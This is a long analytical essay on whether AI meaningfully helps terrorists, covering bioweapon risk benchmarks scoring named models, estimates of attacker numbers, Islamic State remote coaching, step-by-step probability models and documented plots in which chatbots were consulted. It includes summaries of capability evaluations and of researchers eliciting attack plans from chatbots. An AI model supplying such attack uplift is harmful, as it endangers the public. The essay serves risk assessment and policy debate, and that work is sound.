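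They have since gone some way in that direction. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can use software and work through a task by themselves, on three computer-based biology tasks that used to need an experienced biologist. Every agent did better than the median expert on all three. The agents were strongest where they could rely on published knowledge and weaker on a task that required new reasoning.

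*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tested the combination more directly by giving language models biological design tools and several rounds in which to improve their designs. The average risk score rose from 0.359 without the tools to 0.475 with them. Claude Fable 5 gained 0.47, one of the largest increases, while Claude Opus 5 started at 0.378 and gained only 0.004. *DRYLAB-Bench* explains this difference as convergence on a limit set by the tools, with low-scoring models catching up and models already near the limit barely improving. The tools helped much less when they didn't measure the property the model was trying to optimise.

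So a user no longer needs to know how to run a design tool, but the quality of the result still depends heavily on the tool. The language model gives more people access to what the specialised programs can do, and the limit of what those programs can do may be rising too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of language models, design tools and automated laboratories, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released nearly as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most have ordinary scientific uses, and the number of tools is weak evidence of how dangerous the most capable one is.

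Amodei expects general models themselves to eventually raise the maximum harm. His example is "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Other living things might be unable to break these bacteria down. In 2024, a group of scientists warned that someone could plausibly create mirror life within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might find a way sooner. For now, the evidence that AI widens access is much better than the evidence that it raises the maximum harm. All the results above come from work done on a computer.

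### How many people are willing

Nobody has measured how many people would kill indiscriminately on a huge scale if they could. Bostrom's one in a million is a plausible guess. He reasons that people vary so much that, for almost any terrible act, someone would choose it, but this is as consistent with one in a billion as with one in a million. At one in a billion, there would be eight such people in the world. If 30 million people became able to kill on that scale, the expected number both able and willing would be 0.03, the same figure we started with.

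*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated if the technology were widely available. Esvelt knows of only one person in history, Aum's virologist Seiichi Endo, who had the right training and would definitely release a pandemic virus if active today. These views are compatible, because people who wanted to carry out such an attack but gave up early would rarely appear in the historical record.

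Esvelt guesses that if scientists identified a virus that could cause a pandemic, the chance of somebody releasing it would be between 0.5 and 3 percent a year. Divided among 30,000 people able to do so, that is between one in six million and one in a million per person per year. This fits Bostrom's guess fairly well, but both are guesses, and Esvelt calls his own hard to judge. The lack of any such attack so far is little evidence either way, because at the time of the interview Esvelt knew of no virus that would start a new pandemic if released, so people with the ability and the desire to release one had none to use.

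Willingness can also change. Amodei observes that murderers follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, although no new technology explains the shift. He thinks the best objection to his own argument is that disease may never become fashionable among killers, because it is slow, can infect the person who spreads it, and offers nothing like the military fantasy that attracts many gunmen. But Bostrom thinks that one successful attack of a new kind would put the idea in other people's minds. If so, the estimate of one in a million might be far too low.

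The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) uses two imaginary worlds to show why motive matters. In one, almost everybody has access to many weapons that could destroy the world. In the other, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can get it. The first world would be preferable, despite its wider access to more weapons, if everyone in it were peaceful and the second contained a few people who longed for the end of the world.

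Bostrom partly answers this uncertainty by arguing that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because we also don't know how many attackers a catastrophe would take. The number might be anywhere from one to 100,000, a range of five factors of ten. If each factor of ten is equally likely to contain the true number, halving the residual covers only about 0.3 of a factor of ten, or 6 percent of the range. An error of two or three times in the estimate of willingness therefore matters little. But the gap between one in a million and one in a billion is a factor of a thousand, which would cover more than half of the range.

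### Whether "able" means able

Counts of able people are soft too. In testimony to Congress, Esvelt (2021) estimated that over 5,000 people with doctorates could generate most known viruses for which a method was available. He began with about two million people who had earned relevant doctorates in the previous thirty years, assumed that one in twenty had the right kind of laboratory training, and assumed that one in twenty of those was skilled enough:

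2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

The answer would be 20,000 if both fractions were one in ten, and 800 if both were one in fifty. Esvelt offers the fractions as cautious assumptions, but they aren't measurements. His later figure of 30,000 is for influenza alone.

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have the information to cause new pandemics by themselves. Ordinary progress in biology would account for that, without chatbots. AI adds people without those skills, and the figure of 30 million only illustrates what this might mean. Nobody has shown that a chatbot enables even one untrained person to do all the work, and CSIS points out that success in a simulation often doesn't carry over to a laboratory. But *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons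 Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that analysts have overestimated tacit knowledge as a barrier.

Ability also comes in degrees, but the arithmetic treats it as all or nothing. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, represents an attack as a series of steps, each of which more powerful actors are more likely to complete. Weak actors are far more numerous, but when an attack takes many steps, the perpetrator is still likely to be powerful, because a small disadvantage at each step leaves weak actors with almost no chance of completing them all. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. The lone attacker whom Amodei fears is therefore the main danger only if AI or something else removes enough steps.

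Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, say the field is "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist and neglects states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes them with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. One reason to take their complaint seriously is that a group with money and a few trained members might need much less help from a chatbot than someone acting alone.

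People may attempt a task even when they overestimate their ability to do it. Sandbrink suggests that if AI makes a laboratory task look achievable, more people will attempt it, and the chance that one of them succeeds will rise. Most would presumably fail, and some would attract police attention in the process.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. People have long said that technology lets ever-smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson has yet to see a data series that shows this for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. Terrorism gives Hanson some support, since no attack in the 25 years after 9/11 has killed as many people. But the argument from ability and motive implies that the damage would change little until people willing to carry out such attacks could acquire the skill required, and would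 then rise sharply. The lack of a trend is therefore evidence against a steady increase, but only weak evidence against a sudden jump.

### Why contagion matters so much

Bostrom imagines two weapons, either of which five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon were one bulky nuclear bomb with a yield of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, though a group such as al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous. If it were a disease that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. Bombers would have to succeed hundreds of times to do as much damage as one release of the disease.

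If each of the thirty willing and able people in the calculation repeated the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, about 5,000 people would die. Killing more would require more bombs. But if just one of the thirty succeeded in spreading a disease that passes from person to person, it could kill more people than all the terrorist bombings in history. Esvelt considers anthrax closer to a chemical weapon than to a pandemic virus because it doesn't spread this way, so the attacker has to produce and disperse enough of it to reach every victim.

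Skill is also a smaller obstacle for most other weapons. An AI can't supply the plutonium for a nuclear bomb, and almost anyone who wants to drive a car into a crowd already knows how. Amodei thinks AI will make cyberattacks much worse, but that they are far less likely to kill people and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Conventional bombs take some skill, so a chatbot might turn some failed bombings into successful ones. But people willing to plant bombs have been finding people able to make them since the days of dynamite, and each bomb has killed only people nearby.

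## The view that AI gives small groups the skills of large organisations

AI might change terrorism in kind even without helping terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. Fishman opens his article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks by claiming that "advanced violence is democratizing". He takes engineered diseases seriously, but thinks they draw attention away from simpler attacks. Terrorists often want a political effect more than a high death toll, and many groups deliberately limit their violence. AI could therefore help them a great deal by letting a few people hit a chosen target from a distance. Fishman discloses that his work gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

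### Accurate enough for terrorists

Advanced armies have long sought weapons that can hit distant targets. Terrorists mostly lacked such weapons, so they got close to their victims, by ambush or by persuading people to die in the attack. Fishman thinks that cheap drones running their own AI will let them attack from a distance too.

Weapons that choose their own targets have serious drawbacks for an army. They make mistakes, they waste money when they fail, and killing the wrong people has political and moral consequences. These drawbacks matter less to a group that attacks unprotected civilians with cheap drones and does not much care which of them it kills. A fairly weak open-weight model could be enough for such a group, and it would run on the drone itself, beyond the model developer's control. The same drone might achieve little on the front in Ukraine, where soldiers hide and use countermeasures.

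Fishman expects attacks of this sort within the next few years, though he concedes that the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East shows autonomous weapons are still unfinished. He doesn't find the delay reassuring. In 2007, he and his colleagues at West Point, the US military academy, wondered why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media, but three years later the group was adopting it in earnest.

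If Fishman is right, attackers will also need less courage. CSIS expects AI to have a modest effect partly because untrained people panic, which a chatbot can't prevent. But launching a drone from a distance takes less nerve than carrying a bomb into a crowd, and the attacker can hope to survive. The pool of possible attackers would then include people who are unwilling to die in an attack.

### What an organisation supplies

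Suppose someone opens a restaurant alone. A chatbot can suggest a menu, explain the hygiene rules, draft a budget and go over what went wrong on a bad night. With that help, the owner may no longer need a partner who knows the trade, but still needs money for the deposit and people to cook and carry plates, which the chatbot can't provide.

An organisation gives an attacker access to specialists in weapons or computers, and to trainers who pass on what they have learned. Other members study the target, plan the attack and work out why the last attempt failed. Comrades keep up the attacker's resolve. The organisation also provides money and materials, and vouches for its members to one another.

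Chatbots can best replace the specialists, planners and reviewers, because they work mostly with words. A small group can describe a failure to a chatbot and ask what to change, where it once would have needed a veteran. But the answer can only be as good as the description, and beginners often don't know which details matter, while an instructor in the room would notice them.

A chatbot can also encourage its user. In *The Handler Was the App*, Ingram compares a spy's handler with a chatbot that remembers its user and responds to the emotion in their voice. Ingram argues that nobody at Google designed a chatbot for that role, and that the behaviour emerged from a system the company had trained to be engaging. But a human handler wants the mission to happen, whereas a chatbot trained only to be engaging might leave its user content to keep talking.

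AI can't supply money or materials, but an AI that replaces accomplices also removes the need to trust them.

### When AI does the work

Organisations supply labour as well as knowledge. A chatbot that only gives advice leaves the work to its user, while an AI agent can do some of it, such as searching records or writing software.

For example, suppose a project takes 300 hours at a computer and 100 hours of physical work. Five people who share it equally spend 80 hours each, while one person working alone spends 400. If a chatbot's advice halves the computer time, that person still needs 250 hours, far more than each member of the team. If an agent does all the computer work, the person needs only 100. A better agent cannot reduce those 100 hours, because they are spent on tasks like buying and testing parts.

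Fishman's precedent is programming, where AI has made good engineers out of mediocre ones and let people who aren't engineers build software. Programming is a favourable case because all of the work takes place on a computer. Violence also takes physical work, so Fishman's argument depends on language models and on cheap robotics, such as self-steering drones that can do some of that work.

### The Islamic State's remote coaches

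The closest precedent for an AI mentor is the coaching that Islamic State members, mostly in Syria and Iraq, gave supporters abroad through encrypted messages in the 2010s. Zammit, in *Islamic State's Virtually Planned Terror Plots*, defines a virtually planned plot as one in which the attackers receive sustained online guidance from the group but have no physical connection to it, such as training in one of its camps. In the estimates Zammit collected, such plots made up between a fifth and a half of Islamic State plots, depending on the region.

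Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017), in *ISIL's Virtual Planners*, argued that virtual planners had "revolutionized jihadist external operations" and could offer all the services of a physical network. In the 2015 plot against Australia's Anzac Day commemorations, for example, a man in Melbourne received online instructions on choosing targets, preparing his tactics, staying committed and getting publicity, according to *The Role of Virtual Planners in the 2015 Anzac Day Terror Plot* (2017).

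Planners could also adapt to the people they coached. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman describe how Rachid Kassim, who handled recruits in France, pressed a young woman to die in a confrontation with the police. When she no longer wanted to do this, he introduced her to two women who were preparing an attack in Paris. The three women had not known each other before, and the attack failed.

Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, analysed 57 plots that the group directed online between 2014 and 2020 and found that 89 percent failed, so about six succeeded. Most of the successful attackers used simple means, such as knives and vehicles. Cragin and Weil (2018), in *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, found that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than those by foreign fighters, people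 who had travelled to join the group. They warned that attacks in Southeast Asia might be a better guide to future ones.

To know how much the coaching helped, we would need to know how the same people would have done without it. GNET's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022), from a research network on extremism and technology, offers a rough comparison. In its data, 29 percent of foreign fighters carried out their attacks, as did 28 percent of everyone else. If all 57 plots Dass studied would have gone ahead without coaches, and 28 percent had succeeded, there would have been about 16 attacks, so the coaching prevented about ten. If none of the plotters would have acted without a coach, the coaching caused all six attacks that succeeded. The real effect could lie between these figures or outside them, because the two studies cover different cases and people who seek out a coach may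 be unusually incompetent.

Dass suggests that the plots failed because the authorities could intercept online messages and because the plotters had no experienced people on the ground. Someone who consults a chatbot avoids writing to a known terrorist, although the company that runs the chatbot may be able to read the conversation. There is also less risk of dealing with undercover police. Zammit had to remove one Australian plot from the count because both of the man's overseas contacts were undercover officers. But a chatbot is no better than a remote human coach at providing experience on the ground.

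Human comrades can also be a liability. *Sometimes They Come Back*, a study of American jihadist plots from 1990 to 2017, found that plots involving someone who had returned from fighting abroad were less likely to succeed, and that a known foreign fighter's presence made detection more likely. An AI adviser has no criminal record or travel history, so it could be an advantage even if it knew less about fighting.

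Chatbots differ from the Islamic State's planners in several other ways:

| | Human planner | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few planners divide their time among many recruits | Available to any number of users at any hour |
| Motive | Wants the attack to succeed | Its maker usually trains it to refuse |
| Contacts | Can introduce recruits to each other | Has no network of supporters |
| Materials | Can sometimes arrange a delivery | Can only advise |
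| Publicity | Ensures that the attack serves the group's strategy | Can draft a statement, but has no movement behind it |

In a 2017 plot to blow up an airliner leaving Sydney, the Islamic State supplied materials, which a chatbot cannot do. It posted the plotters a partly built bomb, which it had not done in earlier plots, according to *Operation Silves*. Islamic State planners usually gave less help than this. In the United States, eight of 38 plots over three years involved contact with them. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, found that the planners more often offered encouragement, suggestions and introductions than direct instructions. A chatbot could provide the encouragement and suggestions, but not the introductions.

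Human planners were also scarce. Dass reports that virtually planned plots became drastically fewer after 2016, by which time several key planners were dead, and that the group later lost most of its territory. Killing a planner ended that person's coaching, but an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded would remain in use. *Foreign Terrorist Fighters*, a review of the threat such fighters pose, finds that human planners still act as go-betweens for sympathisers abroad and have begun to use generative AI.

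This precedent suggests that a remote mentor can produce more attempts without making most of them competent. The deadliest attack with a remote coach is not a clear exception, because the attackers seem to have had an organisation in Russia as well. In March 2024, gunmen killed more than 130 people at a Moscow concert hall. Reports suggest that the Islamic State's Afghan branch recruited and guided them through the messaging app Telegram, but Dass points out that they probably also had help from a wider network in Russia, where police found explosives and other weapons.

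### Groups with their own AI staff

Organisations can use AI too. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, argues from interviews with former members of Boko Haram that the group has made AI part of its combat and daily operations, and that others will follow. On this interpretation, AI is a permanent capability that the group staffs, funds and controls as it would a bomb-making workshop. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* says that both of the group's main factions have specialist units to query the models and to advise and train commanders. If one member dies or defects, the rest of the unit still knows how to use the tools.

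ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says these teams have between five and 20 people. It also reports that Juelich infers other Islamic State affiliates have probably received similar training, because the Islamic State spreads technical skills through its branches.

Juelich's interpretation supports only part of Fishman's argument. A team of five advising a whole faction shows how few people it now takes to provide specialist advice. But Boko Haram was already a large organisation, and AI has strengthened it without making it unnecessary. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), leaders let only trusted, trained operators of certain ranks use AI, in order to keep control. The operators learned partly from foreign trainers, which suggests getting the most out of these models took skills an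 isolated beginner might not have. Newer models may require less skill, but they may also be harder to misuse.

The units are better evidence of what commanders believe about AI than of what it does for them. Broekaert and Clarke observe that a terrorist group can innovate without becoming more efficient. Juelich doesn't measure how much Boko Haram gained from AI or claim that the group needed AI to carry out any of its attacks.

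### Whether a better adviser changes the attacker

Many analysts would accept most of this and still call it a change in degree. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works against terrorist activity online, said that terrorists were using AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities" (reprinted in the African security magazine ADF, 2026). Hersman, the former head of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, described Boko Haram's use of AI to the Washington Examiner as "operational assistance". Terrorists have long had manuals, veterans and remote coaches, and on this view a chatbot is just a better adviser.

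The reply is that an AI adviser can become good enough to replace the rest of the cell. Suppose 1,000 people in a country want to carry out a kind of bombing that takes five people, but only 20 of them ever find four others they trust, making four cells. If AI doubles each cell's chance of success, there will be twice as many successful bombings, which is a change in degree. If AI instead lets one person do the work of five, all 1,000 become possible attackers. Even if nine in ten lack the money, materials or nerve, 100 remain, compared with four cells before. The bombs would be the same, but the attackers would be individuals who could never have formed a cell.

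If AI gave small groups the skills of large organisations, that would be a change in kind, because it would bring in new actors. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, from the think tank that publishes the Global Terrorism Index, shows how easily changes in degree and in kind can be confused. It says that AI is making existing violence more efficient without creating new categories of it, but then describes a "qualitative shift" because a smaller force with AI advice may be harder to wear down than a larger, less disciplined one.

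It is less clear whether the change is happening. Lone attackers are not new, and GNET found that they committed 67 percent of completed attacks. Supporting Fishman's view would require evidence that individuals are starting to carry out the more complicated attacks that have usually taken a group. CSIS accepts that AI lets individuals and small groups do tasks that used to require more people, money and time. But an attacker who can do most of the tasks will still fail if they can't do an essential one.

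How far one person can replace a cell therefore depends on the attack. In November 2015, Islamic State attackers struck several places in Paris on the same evening, which one person could not have done however much advice they had. One person might be able to do it with several drones, if they could operate them all and the drones worked reliably, so Fishman's case is strongest where AI controls the weapon as well as helping with the plan.

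## How small gains at each step can add up

Suppose CSIS is right that AI will make attackers only modestly better at each thing they have to do. It doesn't follow that they will carry out only modestly more attacks. An attack takes several steps, and failing at any one of them usually ruins the plan, so improvements at different steps multiply. A simple model shows how:

expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance of passing each step, multiplied together × chance that nobody stops the plot

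### Five steps

The same arithmetic applies to a job applicant who has to get through five interviews. If the chance of passing each one is 50 percent, the chance of getting the job is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031

Coaching that raises an applicant's chance of passing each of five interviews from 50 to 70 percent makes the applicant only 1.4 times as likely to pass any one interview, but 5.4 times as likely to pass all five and get the job. If the coaching helps with only three of the interviews, the applicant is 2.7 times as likely to get the job.

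Now suppose one interviewer wants ten years' experience and accepts only one in a thousand applicants who lack it. Coaching can't supply the experience, so the applicant's overall chance can't exceed 0.1 percent, even if they are certain to pass the other four interviews.

| Chance at each step | Chance of passing all five | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 50% | 3.1% | |
| Three rise to 70% | 8.6% | 2.7 times |
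| All five rise to 70% | 16.8% | 5.4 times |
| One at 0.1%, four at 50% | 0.006% | |
| One at 0.1%, four rise to 70% | 0.024% | 3.8 times |
| One at 0.1%, four rise to 100% | 0.1% | 16 times |

Terrorists also have to avoid the police. If the police stop 80 percent of plots that would otherwise succeed, 20 in every 100 go ahead. If they stop only 60 percent, 40 go ahead, so successful attacks double even though the attackers are no more skilled. *AI and Bomb Plots*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, treats this as a separate way AI could increase the risk, either by advising attackers on how to stay hidden or by reducing their need to contact other people for help.

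These effects multiply too. If there were 100 attempts a year, each with five steps that had a 50 percent chance of success, and police stopped 80 percent of plots, we would expect about 0.6 successful attacks a year. If the chance of success at each step rose to 70 percent and police stopped 60 percent of plots, we would expect 6.7, nearly eleven times as many.

Simple attacks have much less room for improvement. Someone with a 90 percent chance of completing each of three steps already succeeds 73 percent of the time, and even perfect advice couldn't multiply that rate by more than 1.4. Better skills should therefore make the largest proportional difference to complicated attacks, which rarely succeed now.

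### One hard step or many middling ones

Sceptics think a terrorist attack usually has a requirement that small gains at other steps can't make up for. According to CSIS, this might be composure, trusted accomplices or practical skill.

People who expect a larger effect think that most attacks consist of several moderately difficult steps. Hersman told the Washington Examiner that AI can remove obstacles even from unsophisticated tasks, such as surveillance and choosing a target. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic and interviewed specialists about what prevents it. Many said that no single technical step blocks every attempt, and compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Removing one slice raises the risk somewhat, and removing several can raise it a great deal.

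Amodei also thinks that one hard step, expertise, has protected us, but he expects AI to remove that barrier. A hard step is good protection only while AI can't help with it. If AI raised the chance of completing the one-in-a-thousand step in the table to one in ten, and the other steps stayed at 50 percent, success would become a hundred times as likely.

Some sceptics point instead to the number of steps an attack requires. In *The Atomic Terrorist?*, the political scientist John Mueller listed 20 barriers that a group would have to overcome to build and set off a nuclear bomb. With a 50 percent chance at each barrier, which Mueller considers absurdly generous, the group would succeed less than once in a million attempts. With a one in three chance at each, it would succeed about once in 3.5 billion.

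But a long list of barriers offers much less protection if something improves the group's chances at all of them at once. With the same figures, raising the chance of passing each barrier from one in three to one in two, a gain of only 1.5 times, makes overall success about 3,300 times as likely. The chance of success is still less than one in a million, and a chatbot couldn't help equally with all 20 barriers, since the group first has to find poorly guarded nuclear material.

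The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice. Mueller says that some of the 20 barriers could have been divided into two or three. Dividing a step doesn't make an attack harder, so if a step with a 50 percent chance of success is split into three equal parts, each part should have a chance of about 79 percent. Giving each part 50 percent would make the attack look four times less likely. Other writers Mueller cites use shorter lists and get much higher chances of success. Ten barriers at 80 percent give about 11 percent, and three at 50 percent give 12.5 percent.

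Calling AI's help "modest" means little unless we know how many steps it applies to. A gain of 1.4 times at each of five steps has about the same overall effect as a gain of 1.18 times at each of ten.

### Where the model goes wrong

Multiplying average chances works only if an attacker's success at one step is unrelated to their success at the next. Real attackers differ in ability. Suppose half of them have a 90 percent chance at every step and the other half have a 10 percent chance. About 30 percent will pass all five steps, nearly all of them from the capable half. The simple model, which uses the average chance of 50 percent, predicts only 3.1 percent.

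If AI raises the weaker half from 10 to 50 percent at every step, the average rises from 50 to 70 percent. The simple model predicts 5.4 times as many successes, but the actual success rate across both halves rises only from 29.5 to 31.1 percent. The weaker half's chance of success, however, rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 32. The number of successful attacks would therefore barely change, but some would now be the work of people who previously had almost no chance of succeeding.

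*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reduces this problem by asking experts for the chance that an attacker passes each step, given that they passed the one before. These chances can still be multiplied, but they are harder to estimate. Improving the odds at one step can also lower them at another. Mueller points out that a group might choose its bomb-makers for loyalty, which would help it stay secret but make the bomb less likely to work.

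Attackers can also try again. If someone has a 20 percent chance of passing a step on each try, three tries give a 49 percent chance of passing at least once. So an AI that made each try three times as fast, but no more likely to work, could more than double the chance of passing for someone who previously had time for only one try. Repetition helps much less with a bottleneck, since ten tries at a one-in-a-thousand step still give only a 1 percent chance.

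How often people try depends on their persistence. In a survey that Righetti uses, biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters estimated that about 35 percent of people who wanted to carry out a lone biological attack would keep working on it for three months, and only about 5 percent for a year. CSIS emphasises that attackers lose more than time when they fail, and Mueller adds that each foiled attempt would show the authorities a weakness they could fix.

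The small losses from bad advice also compound. A tool that lowers the chance of success at each of five steps from 50 to 45 percent cuts the overall chance of success by about 41 percent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* estimated that AI available in 2025 would slightly hinder attackers at several points in two of its nine cybercrime scenarios, and that the expected harm in those scenarios would fall. This is weak evidence, because the estimates came from language models playing experts, and the study attributes some of the fall to the way those models expressed their uncertainty. Still, a beginner who can't tell good instructions from bad could lose more from errors than an expert would.

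If we model an attack as a fixed list of steps, we also assume that attackers stick to one plan. If two methods each have an independent 30 percent chance of working and an attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 51 percent. Blocking one method reduces this only to 30 percent. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, give the example of airport metal detectors, which reduced hijackings, but terrorists turned to other methods, including hostage-taking and attempted assassinations, which killed about as many civilians. A chatbot could make alternatives easier to find, so a bottleneck in one kind of attack may give little protection against an attacker who is willing to use another.

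### How many people try

The number of attempts has no upper limit, unlike the chance of passing a step, which can't exceed 100%. This may be why the human experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling* disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. The lack of a limit also means that AI could greatly increase the number of attacks without making any attacker more skilled.

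AI could lead more people to attempt a difficult attack by making it look possible, as Sandbrink suggested. Righetti assumes that if AI became a good enough laboratory coach and planner, the share of science graduates who tried to make a dangerous virus in a given year would double, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. For people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the assumed share stays at 0.3 per million. This makes them more willing to try than other science graduates, contrary to Amodei's assumption. These figures are judgements, and Righetti notes that experts disagree about them.

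The newcomers may be less skilled than the people who were already attempting attacks. In the model of computer crime in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), AI draws less skilled people into attempting the most difficult intrusions, and most of them fail. Suppose 100 skilled attackers each try once and 20 percent succeed. If AI leads 200 beginners to try once as well and 5 percent succeed, the average success rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, but successful attacks rise from 20 to 30. Someone who looked only at the success rate would wrongly conclude that AI had made us safer.

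CSIS expects AI to improve recruitment, which would also increase the number of attempts. If a recruiter persuades twice as many people to attack, and the new recruits are as capable as the old ones, the expected number of successful attacks doubles.

AI may also give people new reasons for violence, such as losing a job, living near a data centre or fearing that AI will cause human extinction. This could increase the number of attempted attacks even if no attacker used AI. In April 2026, a man who had allegedly written about the fear of extinction was accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. A few days earlier, somebody had fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a local data centre. Neither attack required advanced skills. Two incidents don't establish a trend, and almost everyone with such worries is peaceful.

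### A large ratio on a small base

Righetti estimates that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent a year to about 1 percent if AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped people produce workable plans for an attack. The chance would be about seven times as high, but it would have risen by less than one percentage point.

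Whether this counts as a large change depends on the consequences. Righetti puts average deaths at 2,000 a year before the change and 14,000 after it. If AI made a minor crime seven times as common, starting from the same very low rate, hardly anyone would notice.

The cumulative risk also depends on how long it lasts. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, gave the example of nuclear terrorism. If the chance of an attack were 10 percent every year, at least one would be almost certain within 50 years. At Righetti's figures, the chance of at least one epidemic in 50 years would rise from about 7 percent to about 40 percent.

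The starting figure is very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for it runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent a year, a 70-fold spread that is much larger than the estimated effect of AI. The ratio between the before and after figures may be more reliable than either figure alone, because an error in, say, the number of people with enough money to try would affect both about equally. Six specialists and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1 percent before and 0.6 percent after, a similar ratio.

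Even a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack is a good reason to take precautions, but if AI raised that chance to 20 percent, governments would surely have reason to do more. Some writers think such differences hardly matter when an attack would be catastrophic. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, which replies to Mueller, calls the difference between a 1 percent and a 20 percent chance "relatively insignificant" in deciding how to respond.

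Downes and Hobbs doubt that anyone has enough data to estimate the probability of nuclear terrorism meaningfully. Published estimates range from one in three billion to more than one in two, partly because they measure different things. The lowest, Mueller's, is for a single attempt. Downes and Hobbs think models are more useful for finding where analysts disagree. Two people whose estimates of AI's effect differ a thousandfold may compare them step by step and find that they disagree only about whether an untrained person can learn laboratory skills from a chatbot, which researchers can test.

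## What attackers have done with chatbots so far

Evidence on attacks with guns, bombs, knives and vehicles now goes beyond models and old analogies. Police have described plots in which someone consulted a chatbot, former members of Boko Haram have explained how the group used several of them, and researchers have asked chatbots for attack plans to see what they would get. None of this work compares attackers who had AI with similar attackers who didn't, so none of it measures uplift. It does show who is asking, what they ask for, and what other help they had.

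### About a dozen plots

In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning an attack on a school, and alleged that the teenager had used AI in the planning. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, begins with this case. It reports at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which terrorists or other extremists used generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters had support from chatbots. The extra case could be an older plot, or one that is hard to class as terrorism or extremism, so the safest figure is about a dozen.

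ICCT looked for plots in which AI played some part in the preparations. It left out propaganda, which many militants and sympathisers already make with AI. That is the right choice for studying capability, but because every plot in the sample involved AI, we can't learn from the sample whether plotters with chatbots get further than plotters without them. The cases are mainly relevant to the question of new actors, such as a teenager who can plan a complicated attack alone and might not have been able to without AI.

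A dozen is a small number compared with the total. The European police agency recorded 45 terrorist attacks in ten EU countries in 2025, about half of which failed or were stopped by the authorities, according to the Associated Press report *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026). If all eleven of ICCT's plots had taken place in the EU that year, they would make up about a quarter of the attacks. But they were spread over nearly two years and two continents, so the known share is much smaller.

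The 45 attacks killed six people, so whatever help attackers in the EU got from chatbots in 2025 can't have added more than six deaths. But we can infer little from this about whether AI makes attacks on a new scale more likely. The attacks that would matter most are very rare, and we would expect most years to pass without one even if the danger had grown several times over.

The count of known plots is also too low, though nobody can say by how much. Investigators may not look for conversations with a chatbot, or may not mention them in public. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* points out that the records are on the companies' servers, and that counter-terrorism authorities have no established legal framework for obtaining them. Police can search a suspect's phone after an arrest, but someone who asked a chatbot about an attack and then gave up would probably never be counted.

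Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly that year. According to Small Wars Journal, which republished their article, plotters used AI to learn, research and plan faster, to visualise scenarios, and to get step-by-step guidance that responded to their questions. The last use is the most interesting, because a search engine can't provide it. The increase is hard to interpret, since plotters would have taken up chatbots along with everyone else even if chatbots didn't help them.

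Some counts also use looser criteria than others. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes three years of findings by MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors jihadist media. One of the study's prominent cases is the New Orleans attack of January 2025, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd and killed 14 people. He had used smart glasses to film the street beforehand. An ordinary phone would have recorded the same footage, and the case is not evidence about chatbots. MEMRI also found that jihadist groups and lone sympathisers had experimented with language models, but this does not establish that the models helped them. Funk, quoted in the article, thinks the biggest benefit may eventually be in exposing unknown weaknesses in infrastructure and security systems. If that forecast is right, it could mean new kinds of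 attack.

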